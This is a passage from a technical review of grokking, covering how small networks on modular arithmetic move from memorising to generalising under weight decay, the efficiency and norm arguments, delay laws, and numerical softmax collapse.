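He and colleagues explain how waves can form that early. The frequencies in each hidden unit compete, and the one with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest. When part of the table is missing, the frequencies still compete, but the gaps disturb the competition, and the network fits the training entries without generalising. On this account, the network is already learning features while it memorises. Weight decay then removes the remaining noise and sharpens the waves over two further stages.

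Wang and colleagues derived similar growth from the training data. Let U, V and W be the strengths of one frequency in a hidden unit's three sets of weights. If the weights are small and the phases are aligned, the strength in the first set changes at the rate

dU/dt ≈ C V W − λU,

where C is a positive constant, and the same rule holds for the other two sets with the letters exchanged. Other frequencies do not enter the equation, so each one grows or decays separately. For networks trained on 80% of the table, the approximate gradient behind this rule had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true one (1 would mean the same direction).

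Small starting weights do not guarantee generalisation, since the network of Wang and colleagues only memorised when they removed weight decay. With suitable weight decay, smaller starting weights shortened their training, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues found that smaller weights lengthened training. The optimisers probably account for much of the difference. Small weights produce small gradients, which slow plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues used Adam, which enlarges the steps when gradients are small.

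Even when the hidden units contain useful features, the output weights may not yet use them well. For two-layer networks with specially constructed starting weights, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that output weights refitted on the training entries alone can generalise before the network itself does, at an arbitrarily low training loss. In their experiments from random starting weights, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss was nearly flat. A one-block transformer even generalised while its training loss rose. The training curve therefore shows little about when the features change.

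Delayed generalisation alone is not evidence of feature learning, because models with fixed features can show it too. Pracher and colleagues list several such linear models, some with the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay as neural networks. These models eventually generalise because their features can represent a solution that does. Fixed features are a much less plausible explanation for modular addition with one-hot inputs. By the theorem on symmetric kernels, at ordinary training fractions, further training with fixed features cannot bring the squared loss far below that of a lookup table.

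The kernel regime thus explains why an early fit fails on unseen entries, but the boundary between fitting and feature learning is less sharp than the simplest account suggests. It also leaves open what moves the features once every training answer is right. Pracher and colleagues propose that weight decay does so by preventing an exact fit. For a two-layer ReLU network with squared error, they calculated that the share of each component of the training targets left unfitted in the kernel regime is

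2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where Λ is the strength of that component in the kernel and λ is the suitably scaled weight decay. If Λ is 100λ, about 2% remains, but if Λ equals λ, 67% does. The largest relative errors are therefore in the components that the starting features represent worst, and these errors can continue to change the features after training accuracy reaches 100%. This mechanism cannot account for the delayed generalisation that Gromov and Kumar and colleagues observed without weight decay.

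## Which solution does weight decay favour, and how does that depend on the amount of data?

A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both get every training entry right, but they need different amounts of weight. Varma and colleagues base their explanation of grokking on this difference. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same parameter norm.

With weight decay, training roughly minimises the sum

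cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (parameter norm)².

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy after the network has fitted every training entry. But they require larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty, and training settles where the two effects balance.

The network adds the two circuits' logits together, so training can weaken the less efficient circuit while strengthening the more efficient one. This lowers the parameter norm without changing the logits on the training entries. The circuits disagree on unseen entries, so the same shift can change nearly every prediction there.

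### What one more example costs

Suppose a network has fitted n entries and the training set grows by one. If the network already gets the new entry right, its weights can stay the same. Otherwise it needs extra weight to fit the entry, and its efficiency falls.

A generalising circuit gets every new entry right, so its efficiency does not depend on n, the number of training entries. A memorising circuit must change for almost every new entry, so it becomes less efficient as n grows. Varma and colleagues expect that storing a handful of entries takes less weight than computing the operation. The two circuits should then be equally efficient at some larger n, called the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours memorising below this size and generalising above it. A very small table may have fewer entries than the critical size, in which case weight decay favours memorising even when the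 network trains on the whole table.

### The norms of lookup weights and wave weights

We can quantify these weight-decay penalties for the hand-built lookup network with a measure from Gu and colleagues, which applies to networks that first turn each number into an embedding. In such a network, a hidden unit's weight for each input number comes from multiplying two trained matrices, the embedding matrix and the hidden layer's weight matrix. For a q × q table, let Z be the resulting matrix of input weights, with one row per hidden unit and 2q columns, and let A be the matrix of output weights. The measure is the Frobenius norm of A times the nuclear norm of Z.

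The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm suits Z because it equals half the smallest possible sum of squared entries across two matrices whose product is Z. Gu and colleagues show that, once the layers have the best relative scale, the network's parameter norm is √3 times the cube root of the whole product.

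The lookup network for a full table has q² hidden units. Each has two input weights of +1, 2q − 2 input weights of −1, and one nonzero output weight of ½. The Frobenius norm of the output weights is therefore

√(q² × ¼) = q/2.

To find the singular values of Z, give the first number's inputs the values u(0), ..., u(q − 1), which add up to zero and whose squares add up to 1, and set the second number's inputs to zero. The unit for (a, b) then receives 2u(a). Every a belongs to q units, so the squares of all the results add up to 4q, and Z stretches this vector by 2√q. The second number's inputs behave in the same way, and two directions remain:

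| Direction | Singular value | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Values adding up to zero over the first or the second number's inputs | 2√q | 2q − 2 |
| The same value on all 2q inputs | (q − 2)√(2q) | 1 |
| Opposite values on the two numbers' inputs | 0 | 1 |

The squares of these singular values add up to 2q³, as they should, because Z has 2q³ entries that are all +1 or −1. The nuclear norm is

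4(q − 1)√q + √2 (q − 2)√q ≈ 5.4 q^(3/2),

and multiplying by q/2 gives about 2.7 q^(5/2). At q = 97, the two norms are 48.5 and about 5,105, and their product is about 248,000. If the network stores only n randomly chosen entries, and n is well above q, the product is roughly 2.7 n√q. Each new entry at q = 97 therefore adds about 26.

For comparison, Gu and colleagues construct a ReLU network that adds modulo q with waves. It needs a number of frequencies m that grows only as log q, with a fixed number of hidden units for each. Leaving out constant factors, the calculation is short:

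- Each unit has 2q input weights of limited size, so its input norm is about √q. For all the units together, the Frobenius norm of Z is about √(mq).
- The nuclear norm is at most the Frobenius norm times the square root of the number of rows, which gives √m × √(mq) = m√q.
- The frequencies share the work of producing the margin, so each output weight is about 1/m. The Frobenius norm of A is then about √(q/m).

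For the wave network, the product is m√q × √(q/m) = q√m, which is at most of order q·√(log q). Increasing q from 97 to 970 multiplies the lookup product by about 320, but the wave network's bound by only about 12. The corresponding factors for the parameter norm are about 6.8 and 2.3.

The lookup figure is only an upper bound on the norm needed to memorise the training entries. Trained networks share hidden units between entries, and some of these solutions may have much smaller norms. A lemma in Gu and colleagues' proof for minimum-norm solutions implies a lower bound. For large q and a fixed training fraction, a network that fits its training entries of the addition table but gets a fixed share of the others wrong has a product of at least about q^(5/4)/√(log q). This still grows faster than the wave network's product. But the two bounds on memorising are far apart, and the wave bound has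 an unspecified constant, so these norms are not enough to determine the critical dataset size at q = 97 or 113.

### A simulation with two fixed tables

Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that efficiency can produce grokking. The simulation replaces the generalising and memorising circuits with fixed lookup tables and trains only the tables' strengths, g and m respectively. On a training entry, both tables add their strength to the logit of the right answer. On an unseen entry, the generalising table adds g to the logit of the right answer and the memorising table adds m to the logit of a wrong one, so the prediction is right only if g is greater than m.

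A table of strength w has a parameter norm of P w^(1/κ), where a lower P means higher efficiency. The exponent imitates a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. The main run had 113 possible answers and a κ of 1.2, with P set to 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one.

The simulation must also make the generalising table slower to learn than the memorising one. Each table's strength is therefore the product of two trained numbers, each of which grows at a rate proportional to the other. One number starts at zero for both tables. The other starts at 1 for the memorising table but at 0.005 for the generalising table, so the generalising table's strength grows very slowly at first.

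With these settings, the memorising table quickly fitted the training entries. The generalising table became noticeable at about step 2,500 and then took over, while the total norm fell and the held-out loss dropped. Grokking disappeared when the researchers changed either condition:

- When they raised P for the generalising table from 1 to 4, making it less efficient than the memorising one, the held-out loss stayed high.
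- When both tables started with the same values, the held-out loss followed the training loss from the beginning, so there was no delay.

The remaining ingredient is a circuit that generalises. Without one, g is zero and the held-out loss is log(112 + e^m), which cannot fall below log 113, the loss of a uniform guess.

Whether the best solution uses one table or both depends on κ. Cross-entropy on the training entries depends only on g + m, so weight decay alone determines how the total is divided between the tables. The penalty for a strength w is proportional to P² w^(2/κ). Suppose the two tables are equally efficient, the total strength is 1, and one table at full strength has a penalty of 1. If κ = 1, two tables at half strength have a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½, so a mixture is better. If κ = 4, their total penalty is √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, so a single table is better.

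The dividing line is κ = 2. At or above it, the more efficient table gets all the strength. Below it, the strengths are proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

At κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3. In the main run the generalising table's P is half the memorising table's, so at the optimum the generalising table is eight times as strong. Near the critical dataset size, even a 10% advantage in P gives a 33% advantage in strength. The decay strength λ does not appear in the formula. It affects the total strength of the tables, but not how that strength is divided between them.

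The proof of this result assumes that the circuits produce identical logits on the training entries and that their penalties add up. Circuits that share hidden units may not meet either condition, so the result does not necessarily rule out mixtures in real ReLU networks, even though these have at least two layers of weights. Varma and colleagues therefore left the question to experiment.

### Four tests at p = 113

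They tested the theory on one-layer transformers with 512 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. The first test measured the efficiency of each solution. They isolated memorising by training networks on random labels. They isolated the rule by training on large parts of the table and keeping only networks in which more than 95% of the logits, by norm, came from the waves that compute the sum.

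They then compared networks whose logits for the right answer were about equally large. Networks trained on random labels needed a larger parameter norm as the number of training examples increased, while the norm of the wave networks showed no such trend. The memorising networks also covered a much wider range of norms, and those at the low end were more efficient than the wave networks, as must happen if the efficiencies of the two solutions cross.

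However, the differences between random starts were large. Varma and colleagues suggest that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. In the wave formula with equal weights, the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer give a margin of 2.41, while the frequencies 1 to 5 give 0.085.

The second test is ungrokking, in which a network loses a rule it has already learned. If a network that generalises continues training on fewer examples than the critical dataset size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and weight decay should slowly replace the rule with stored answers. Slow feature learning alone gives no reason to expect this, because the network already has the useful features.

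Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until the networks got every entry right, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining entries fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material (catastrophic forgetting), but here the smaller training set contained nothing new.

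Final accuracy changed sharply over a narrow range in the number of remaining examples. The third test repeated this with different strengths of weight decay and produced almost the same curve each time, as the theory predicts. Networks also lost the rule on many of nine further tasks, which included other modular operations and permutation groups. On most of them, the threshold number of examples again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

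In the fourth test, Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking, in which held-out accuracy rises late and only to a middling level. This should occur near the critical dataset size if the two circuits can coexist there. It is hard to produce because training takes extremely long with so few examples and the critical size varies between random starts. They therefore trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one of these finished at 83% held-out accuracy.

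Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before changing. One network with 1,532 training examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues think the network had learned a more efficient generalising circuit, but they did not identify the circuits. Six runs show that partial generalisation can last until the end of training, but it may not be permanent, since the researchers expect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more time.

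Ungrokking is the strongest of the four results, because it follows from the theory and would seem odd without it. The efficiency measurements are less direct, because they use random labels in place of memorised sums and compare the size of the correct answer's logit, whereas the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

### How many examples is critical?

The starting weights strongly affect the number of examples at which a network generalises. Three experiments at p = 113 give very different figures:

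| Experiment | Criterion | Training examples | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, starting from a network that generalises | about 70% accuracy remains | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues, starting from random weights | about 70% accuracy after very long training | about 2,000 | 16% |
| Gu and colleagues, starting from random weights | 100% accuracy in all five runs within 80,000 steps | 2,936 | 23% |

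Gu and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer instead of a transformer, which may explain part of the difference between the last two rows but cannot explain the gap between the first two. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. On small training sets, the networks that started from a generalising solution also reached a lower training loss than those that started at random. Training from random weights therefore does not always reach the solution with the lowest loss, and a network may keep memorising even when there is enough data for weight decay to favour the generalising solution.

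Most later studies measure how many examples a network needs to generalise within a step limit. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained an 11,856-parameter transformer on small modular tasks and counted a run as successful if held-out accuracy reached 70%. For ab + cd modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, none of five runs succeeded with 10% of the inputs, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. Modulo 7, all three runs succeeded with 10% and none with 5%. Ootani attributes such thresholds to the critical dataset size. The sharp rise fits that explanation, but the experiment did not compare the norms of memorising and generalising circuits. It also stopped after at most 1,500 epochs, so some unsuccessful runs might have succeeded later.

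### When the strength of weight decay matters

Varma and colleagues' third test shows that the strength of weight decay hardly affects which circuit dominates after long training. But it affects whether a network started from scratch generalises in the available time, or at all. In Ootani's experiments, the share of successful runs rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero as it increased further. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) likewise reports memorisation when weight decay is too weak and collapse when it is too strong.

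The theory of Pracher and colleagues suggests why strong weight decay fails. For a single wave that helps to compute the sum, they approximate the strength that the kernel finally reaches as

Λ = √(λ² + c) − λ,

where c depends on the training target and on how readily the remaining error strengthens the wave. By their formula for the unfitted share, 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), the network's output then contains 82% of the wave that the training answers require if c = 1 and λ = 0.1, but only 38% at λ = 0.5 and 6% at λ = 2. Above some value of λ, the waves are too weak for the network to generalise, and at still higher values it cannot even fit its training entries. When Pracher and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they found the predicted regions.

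This is consistent with the ungrokking result. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, increasing the weight decay λ reduces the total strength of the memorising and generalising circuits without changing the ratio between them. If λ is large enough, both circuits are too weak for the network to fit its training set. The critical dataset size can therefore be independent of weight decay only at smaller values of λ.

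### Generalising with a rising norm

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that neither weight decay nor a falling parameter norm is necessary for generalisation. They trained a teacher transformer on 35% of a table modulo 113 until it generalised. They then trained a student transformer on 20% of a table modulo 107, using both the right answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation.

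The student generalised quickly on both addition and subtraction, even without weight decay, and its weight norm kept rising. Networks trained normally on the same 20% did not generalise within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. A network can therefore generalise without its total norm falling first. But the efficiency argument concerns the norm needed to produce logits of a given size, and a network can become more efficient while its norm rises if its logits grow fast enough.

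The experiment also provides little evidence about the critical dataset size as Varma and colleagues define it. Singh and colleagues use the term for the smallest amount of data with which a network generalises, and estimate it at about 25% of the table from runs with a step limit. Their 20% is about 2,290 examples, but Varma and colleagues saw a transformer generalise modulo 113 from 1,532 examples after about 18 million epochs. The student also had the teacher's probabilities, which contain information that the training answers do not.

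A different check uses a task in which the final solution has the larger norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on sparse parity, the kind of odd-or-even task that Pearce and colleagues also used. In all 15 runs, held-out accuracy rose together with training accuracy or before it. By the end of training, the paper's measure of the parameter norm was 1.64 to 1.97 times its value when the network first fitted its training examples. The efficiency account would predict this lack of delay if there was no inefficient memorising solution to replace. The result is weak support, however, because growth in the logits can also raise the norm.

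Some networks generalise late without any weight decay, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge is the largest gap in their explanation. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), transformers trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 all generalised within 6,000 steps with weight decay, while some without it took more than 500,000. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why removing weight decay usually slows generalisation but does not always prevent it, though they did not examine this in any of their four tests.

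## How does a network move from one solution to the other, and what sets the delay?

The efficiency argument predicts which solution weight decay eventually favours, but not how the weights reach it or how many steps that takes.

### Sliding along the weights that fit

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the move between solutions with a model with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts at the weights (−1, 1) and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Training first raises both weights equally, to about (0, 2). This pair fits the example but gives 2 for 3 + 1 and 6 for 1 + 3. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line of fitting pairs to about (1, 1), which has the smallest norm on that line and computes ordinary addition.

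The two speeds follow from the gradient. With squared error and a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), the sum S = w₁ + w₂ and the difference D = w₂ − w₁ change at the rates

dS/dt = −4(S − 2) − 2λS and dD/dt = −2λD.

The error on the training example depends only on S, while the errors on other sums depend mostly on D. At λ = 0.01, the training error shrinks tenfold in about 0.6 units of time, but D takes 115 units to shrink by the same factor. Halving λ doubles the time for D and leaves the time for the training error almost unchanged.

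In a real network, the weights with zero loss form a curved surface in a space of many thousands of dimensions. Musat proves that the loss gradient near this surface is almost perpendicular to it, and that the deviation from perpendicular shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the surface. The loss can therefore keep the network near the surface but can barely move it along the surface. Weight decay moves it along the surface in whichever direction lowers the weight norm fastest.

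The theorems assume squared error, a smooth network, infinitesimal steps and a weight decay close to zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the same fast and slow stages for regression, and notes that in classification the zero-loss surface lies "at infinity". Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so neither theory directly covers the many experiments that use it.

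Musat also simulated the slow stage by itself, on addition modulo 37 with 512 ReLU units. Counting each pair of numbers in one order only, the table has 703 entries, and 70% of them served as training data. At every step, the simulation replaced the output weights with the smallest ones that fit all the training entries exactly. Only the input weights moved, and they moved so as to reduce

(sum of squared input weights) + (sum of squares of the smallest output weights that fit).

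The training error was therefore zero throughout training. Held-out accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, by which time the input weights had arranged the numbers in circles. Reducing the norm is enough to produce both the waves and the delay, at least when the output weights adapt instantly. In small networks that Musat trained normally, the weight updates came closest to the norm-reducing direction just as the networks began to generalise.

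Where the weights end up depends on which norm the penalty measures. In the two-weight model, |w₁| + |w₂| equals 2 everywhere on the line between (0, 2) and (2, 0), so a penalty on that sum would not move the weights along the line from (0, 2). A penalty on the largest weight would move them to (1, 1), as ordinary weight decay does. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a proof that AdamW's weight decay acts in the long run as a cap on the largest weight.

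### A law for the delay

Let V be the squared parameter norm, V_mem its value when the network first fits the training entries, and V_post its value after the network generalises. If V shrinks exponentially at a rate γ per step, then V = V_mem e^(−γt), and it reaches V_post after

t = ln(V_mem / V_post) / γ

steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tests this formula on one-layer transformers that trained on half of each table, using AdamW with a step size η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1. For addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell from about 3,900 towards 300 at a fitted rate of 0.0014 per step. The predicted delay is ln(13)/0.0014, or about 1,830 steps. The same calculation for multiplication gives:

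| Operation modulo 97 | V_mem | V_post | γ | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,900 | 300 | 0.0014 | 1,830 | 1,000 |
| Multiplication | 9,622 | 394 | 0.00156 | 2,050 | 3,320 |

Both predictions have the right order of magnitude, but the first is too long and the second, for multiplication, is too short. The paper attributes the longer delay for multiplication to its larger norms. But the logarithm in the law reduces the effect of that difference, so the predicted delay for multiplication is only 12% longer than the first delay. In the experiment it was more than three times as long.

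The larger norm is hard to explain. Apart from the row and column for zero, multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the numbers renamed, and the renaming makes no difference to a network that learns its own embeddings. This casts doubt on the paper's explanation that the norm is larger because the multiplication table has a richer structure.

Held-out accuracy also rose at different points in the norm's decline for the two tasks. The measured norms closely fit the curve V = Aρ^t + C, where ρ = 1 − γ and C is a floor that V approaches but never reaches. By this curve, V was still about 1,200 when the addition networks generalised, four times their floor. When the multiplication networks generalised, it was about 450, close to their floor of 394.

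Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ = 0.999 at each step, which multiplies the *squared* norm by about 0.998. Weight decay alone would therefore give γ = 0.002. The paper's fitted rate of 0.0014 is slower than this, as one would expect if the loss gradient keeps pushing some of the weights back up to preserve the fit. The paper instead compares 0.0014 with 0.001 and credits AdamW with speeding up the shrinkage. Some of its own predictions, such as 1,322 steps for norms of 4,297 and 307, match a rate of 0.002 instead of the fitted one.

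The law is more accurate when only the weight decay changes. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 increased the total time to generalise sixfold, from 2,100 to 12,700 steps, but these totals include the time needed to fit the training entries. The delay alone, back-calculated from the paper's adjusted figures, rose about twelvefold, from about 1,000 to about 12,000 steps. The law predicts a factor of 8.5. At λ = 0.01, no run generalised within 15,000 steps, which is consistent with the law's prediction that accuracy would rise only after more than 100,000.

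*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a weaker dependence on weight decay. The timing scales as λ^(−0.64), so a tenfold cut in weight decay makes the wait about 4.4 times as long. If that timing includes the steps spent on memorising, that would explain part of the disagreement. The norm also fell in this study, to a median of 0.42 times its memorising value by the time generalisation began.

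The gap between the law and the measurements is larger when the step size changes. The law implies that reducing η twentyfold should lengthen the delay about twentyfold, as long as the norms stay similar. In the delay-law experiments, the total time rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps at η = 0.002 to about 100,000 at η = 0.0001. Changing norms can't plausibly explain the difference, because the logarithm would have to become about six times larger, which would need a ratio of V_mem to V_post in the millions.

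The formula is not yet very useful for predicting the delay in a single run. Over 60 runs with the same settings, its average error was 34.6%, and it nearly always overestimated the delay. The delays varied by only about 19% around their mean, so guessing the mean every time would have been more accurate.

The law also requires measured values for both norms and the rate, and it assumes that a network generalises once its norm is low enough. The formula has no term for the features that have to form in the meantime.

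### How the waves form in the meantime

In the account of He and colleagues, those features emerge as frequencies compete inside each hidden unit. The growth rule of Wang and colleagues, dU/dt ≈ CVW − λU, shows why a small lead is enough to win. If a frequency has the same strength s in all three of a unit's sets of weights, and weight decay is negligible, then

ds/dt = Cs², which gives s(t) = s₀ / (1 − Cs₀t).

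Suppose one frequency starts with a magnitude of 1 and another with 1.1. By the time the second has grown a hundredfold, to 110, the first has reached only 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold difference. Poorly aligned phases also slow a frequency's growth. The growth rate is proportional to the cosine of the phase error, so an error of 60° halves the initial rate.

Weight decay adds a term −λs to these equations, so a frequency grows only if s is greater than λ/C and shrinks otherwise. The equations hold only while the weights are small and the network's outputs are negligible, so they describe how the winning frequency emerges but not the later clean-up.

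In the three-stage account by He and colleagues, the competition happens in the first stage, when the network memorises, and the clean-up happens in the other two. The balance between reducing the loss and reducing the weights determines when each stage ends and the next begins.

Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) also has three stages, which He and colleagues list as lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, summarise the first two. At first the output weights fit the training answers while the hidden units barely change, because the signal that reaches them is mostly noise. Later, that signal starts to reflect the task. Each hidden unit then increases

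½ ‖Yᵀf‖²,

where f lists the unit's values on the training examples and Y holds the centred answers. This quantity measures how closely the unit's output follows the answers. During this stage each unit climbs nearly independently of the others, and the peaks it can reach are the useful features.

Tian describes the hidden layer as close to random at the memorising stage, when the network fits its training entries, whereas He and colleagues describe the frequencies as already competing by then. Swaroop recovered nearly all of the generalising solution from ReLU networks at the memorising stage, which favours the account of He and colleagues for such networks. Large starting weights prolong the kernel regime, and Tian's account may well be the better description there.

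Either way, the delay includes more than the time needed to shrink the norm. If the waves are nearly complete when the network fits its training entries, only the clean-up remains. If they have hardly begun to form, the delay also depends on how quickly the gradients build them, which may be why the step size affects the delay so much more than the delay law predicts.

### Generalising without weight decay

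Norm descent needs something that lowers the norm, such as weight decay, which Gromov's plain gradient descent did not use. But a network can reach 100% training accuracy while substantial squared error remains, and training to reduce that error can keep changing its features.

Once a network trained with cross-entropy gets every training entry right, most of the remaining gradient goes into scaling up its weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains that in many networks, increasing every weight by the same factor scales up all the logits together, which lowers the loss without changing any predictions. In the paper's trained networks, the updates aligned with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

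The rest of the gradient still improves the network's margin. As Prieto and colleagues note, Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that networks with this scaling property keep increasing their margin relative to their norm after they have fitted every example. This result gives some support to Varma and colleagues' conjecture that gradient descent favours efficient circuits even without weight decay.

But the process is extremely slow. Let m be the log-odds of the right answer, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all the other answers. When m is large, the gradient is proportional to e^(−m). If m grows at a rate proportional to the gradient, it increases only as the logarithm of the training time, and every tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to m.

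Prieto and colleagues tested whether growth along the weights causes the delay by removing it. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, subtracts from the gradient g the part that points along the weights θ:

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained in this way without weight decay reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period in which it only memorised. Ordinary training, also without weight decay, made no progress on the held-out entries.

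This result is hard to reconcile with norm descent. When a step is perpendicular to the weights, the new squared norm equals the old one plus the squared length of the step, by Pythagoras' theorem. The norm therefore never falls during a run made up of such steps, yet the network still generalises. The efficiency argument still applies, as it did to Singh and colleagues' student network, because better features can produce larger logits from nearly the same norm.

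### When rounding stops training

Without weight decay, the logits grow until they reach the limits of computer arithmetic. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which store about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1.

Cross-entropy requires such a sum. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the example of three logits, 9, −9 and −9, of which the first belongs to the right answer. The standard calculation subtracts the largest logit from all three and adds up the exponentials:

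1 + e^(−18) + e^(−18) ≈ 1 + 0.00000003.

The computer rounds this to 1, so it reports a loss of exactly zero and a gradient of zero for the right answer. It still computes the small gradients for the two wrong answers correctly, because these don't involve adding anything to 1. The rounding starts when the log-odds m exceed about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities, and argue that it explains why many networks don't generalise without weight decay. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113. When they trained on 40% of the table, held-out accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, it began to rise but stopped rising when the rounding began, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. Manually setting the gradients for the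 correct answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

StableMax, a remedy for the rounding problem, replaces the exponential e^x in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this change, the networks generalised from 40% of the table without weight decay, while their parameter norm rose substantially. However, StableMax changes the loss and its gradients at every stage of training, as well as the rounding.

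In a cleaner test, Barron and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that it never adds a tiny number to 1, which removes the rounding error without changing the loss. A two-layer network learning a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay reached 61% held-out accuracy by about step 1,250 with either version. At that point the standard version hit the rounding limit and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected version's rose to 85%. Rounding error therefore reduced held-out accuracy in this run, but removing it didn't bring the network to 100%.

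Rounding also accounts for an older explanation of late generalisation. Thilak and colleagues reported in *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) that networks trained with Adam go through long flat stretches of near-zero loss, interrupted by sudden spikes, and that held-out accuracy often jumps at the spikes. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. According to Barron and colleagues, the spikes arise in four steps:

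1. The log-odds of every training entry pass the rounding limit, and the gradients almost vanish.
2. Adam's running average decays towards zero.
3. A few entries drift back below the limit, and their gradients return abruptly.
4. Adam divides these gradients by the tiny average and takes an enormous step.

The spikes disappeared with the corrected calculation. Adam's default settings make them likely. Adam adds a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the running average to avoid dividing by zero. With weight decay, the log-odds should settle near log(1/ε), or about 18.4, just above the limit of 16.6. An ε of 10⁻⁷ or more would keep the log-odds below that limit.

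The spikes are not necessary for generalisation, and with weight decay they hinder it. On addition modulo 31, transformers averaged 94% held-out accuracy with the standard calculation, 97% with StableMax and 100% with the corrected calculation. In networks that rescale their internal values before the output layer and have no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, which makes later steps smaller relative to them. Barron and colleagues regard this as an accidental reduction of the learning rate, which could explain why spikes sometimes seemed to help.

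Networks trained without weight decay can fail to generalise for reasons other than the 32-bit limit. Nanda and colleagues computed their loss in 64-bit arithmetic, and their run without weight decay still didn't generalise. It may have reached the 64-bit limit, or its gradients may have become too small to have much effect.

### Noise and volume instead of norm

Two other explanations borrow from statistical physics and Bayesian statistics. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network that memorises is stuck in a dip of the loss, penalty included, with a barrier between it and a better solution. Training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, and a run of lucky kicks eventually carries the network over the barrier. The waiting time follows Arrhenius' law for chemical reactions:

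waiting time ∝ exp(barrier height / T), with T ∝ learning rate / batch size.

If the network has to cross a barrier, the number of steps should depend strongly on batch size. Doubling the batch size would turn an exponential factor of e⁵, or about 150, into e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Norm descent, by contrast, predicts almost no change in the number of steps. It also doesn't require a barrier, because the network can move to the other solution at nearly constant loss.

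The paper reproduced delayed generalisation by deliberately trapping networks in such states, so the mechanism can cause the delay. But it can't be a general explanation for modular tables, because networks trained by Nanda and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues generalised late without batch noise. Both groups computed every gradient on the whole training set.

Noise could still contribute in networks trained on batches. A smaller step size lowers T, which would help to explain why small step sizes slowed the transformers disproportionately in the delay-law experiments. Those experiments do not test this idea, because the batch size stayed at 512.

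Cullen and colleagues use singular learning theory, which compares solutions by the volume of nearby weights that are almost as good. With two weights, this volume is the area where the loss is below ε. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the area is a disc of size πε. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the area is a strip of size 4√ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. The exponent of ε, here 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, is the local learning coefficient. When ε is small, a solution with a lower coefficient has a larger volume of almost equally good weights nearby.

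A Bayesian learner weighs all possible weights by how well they explain the data. For n examples, the cost of a region around a solution is approximately

n × (training loss) + (local learning coefficient) × log n.

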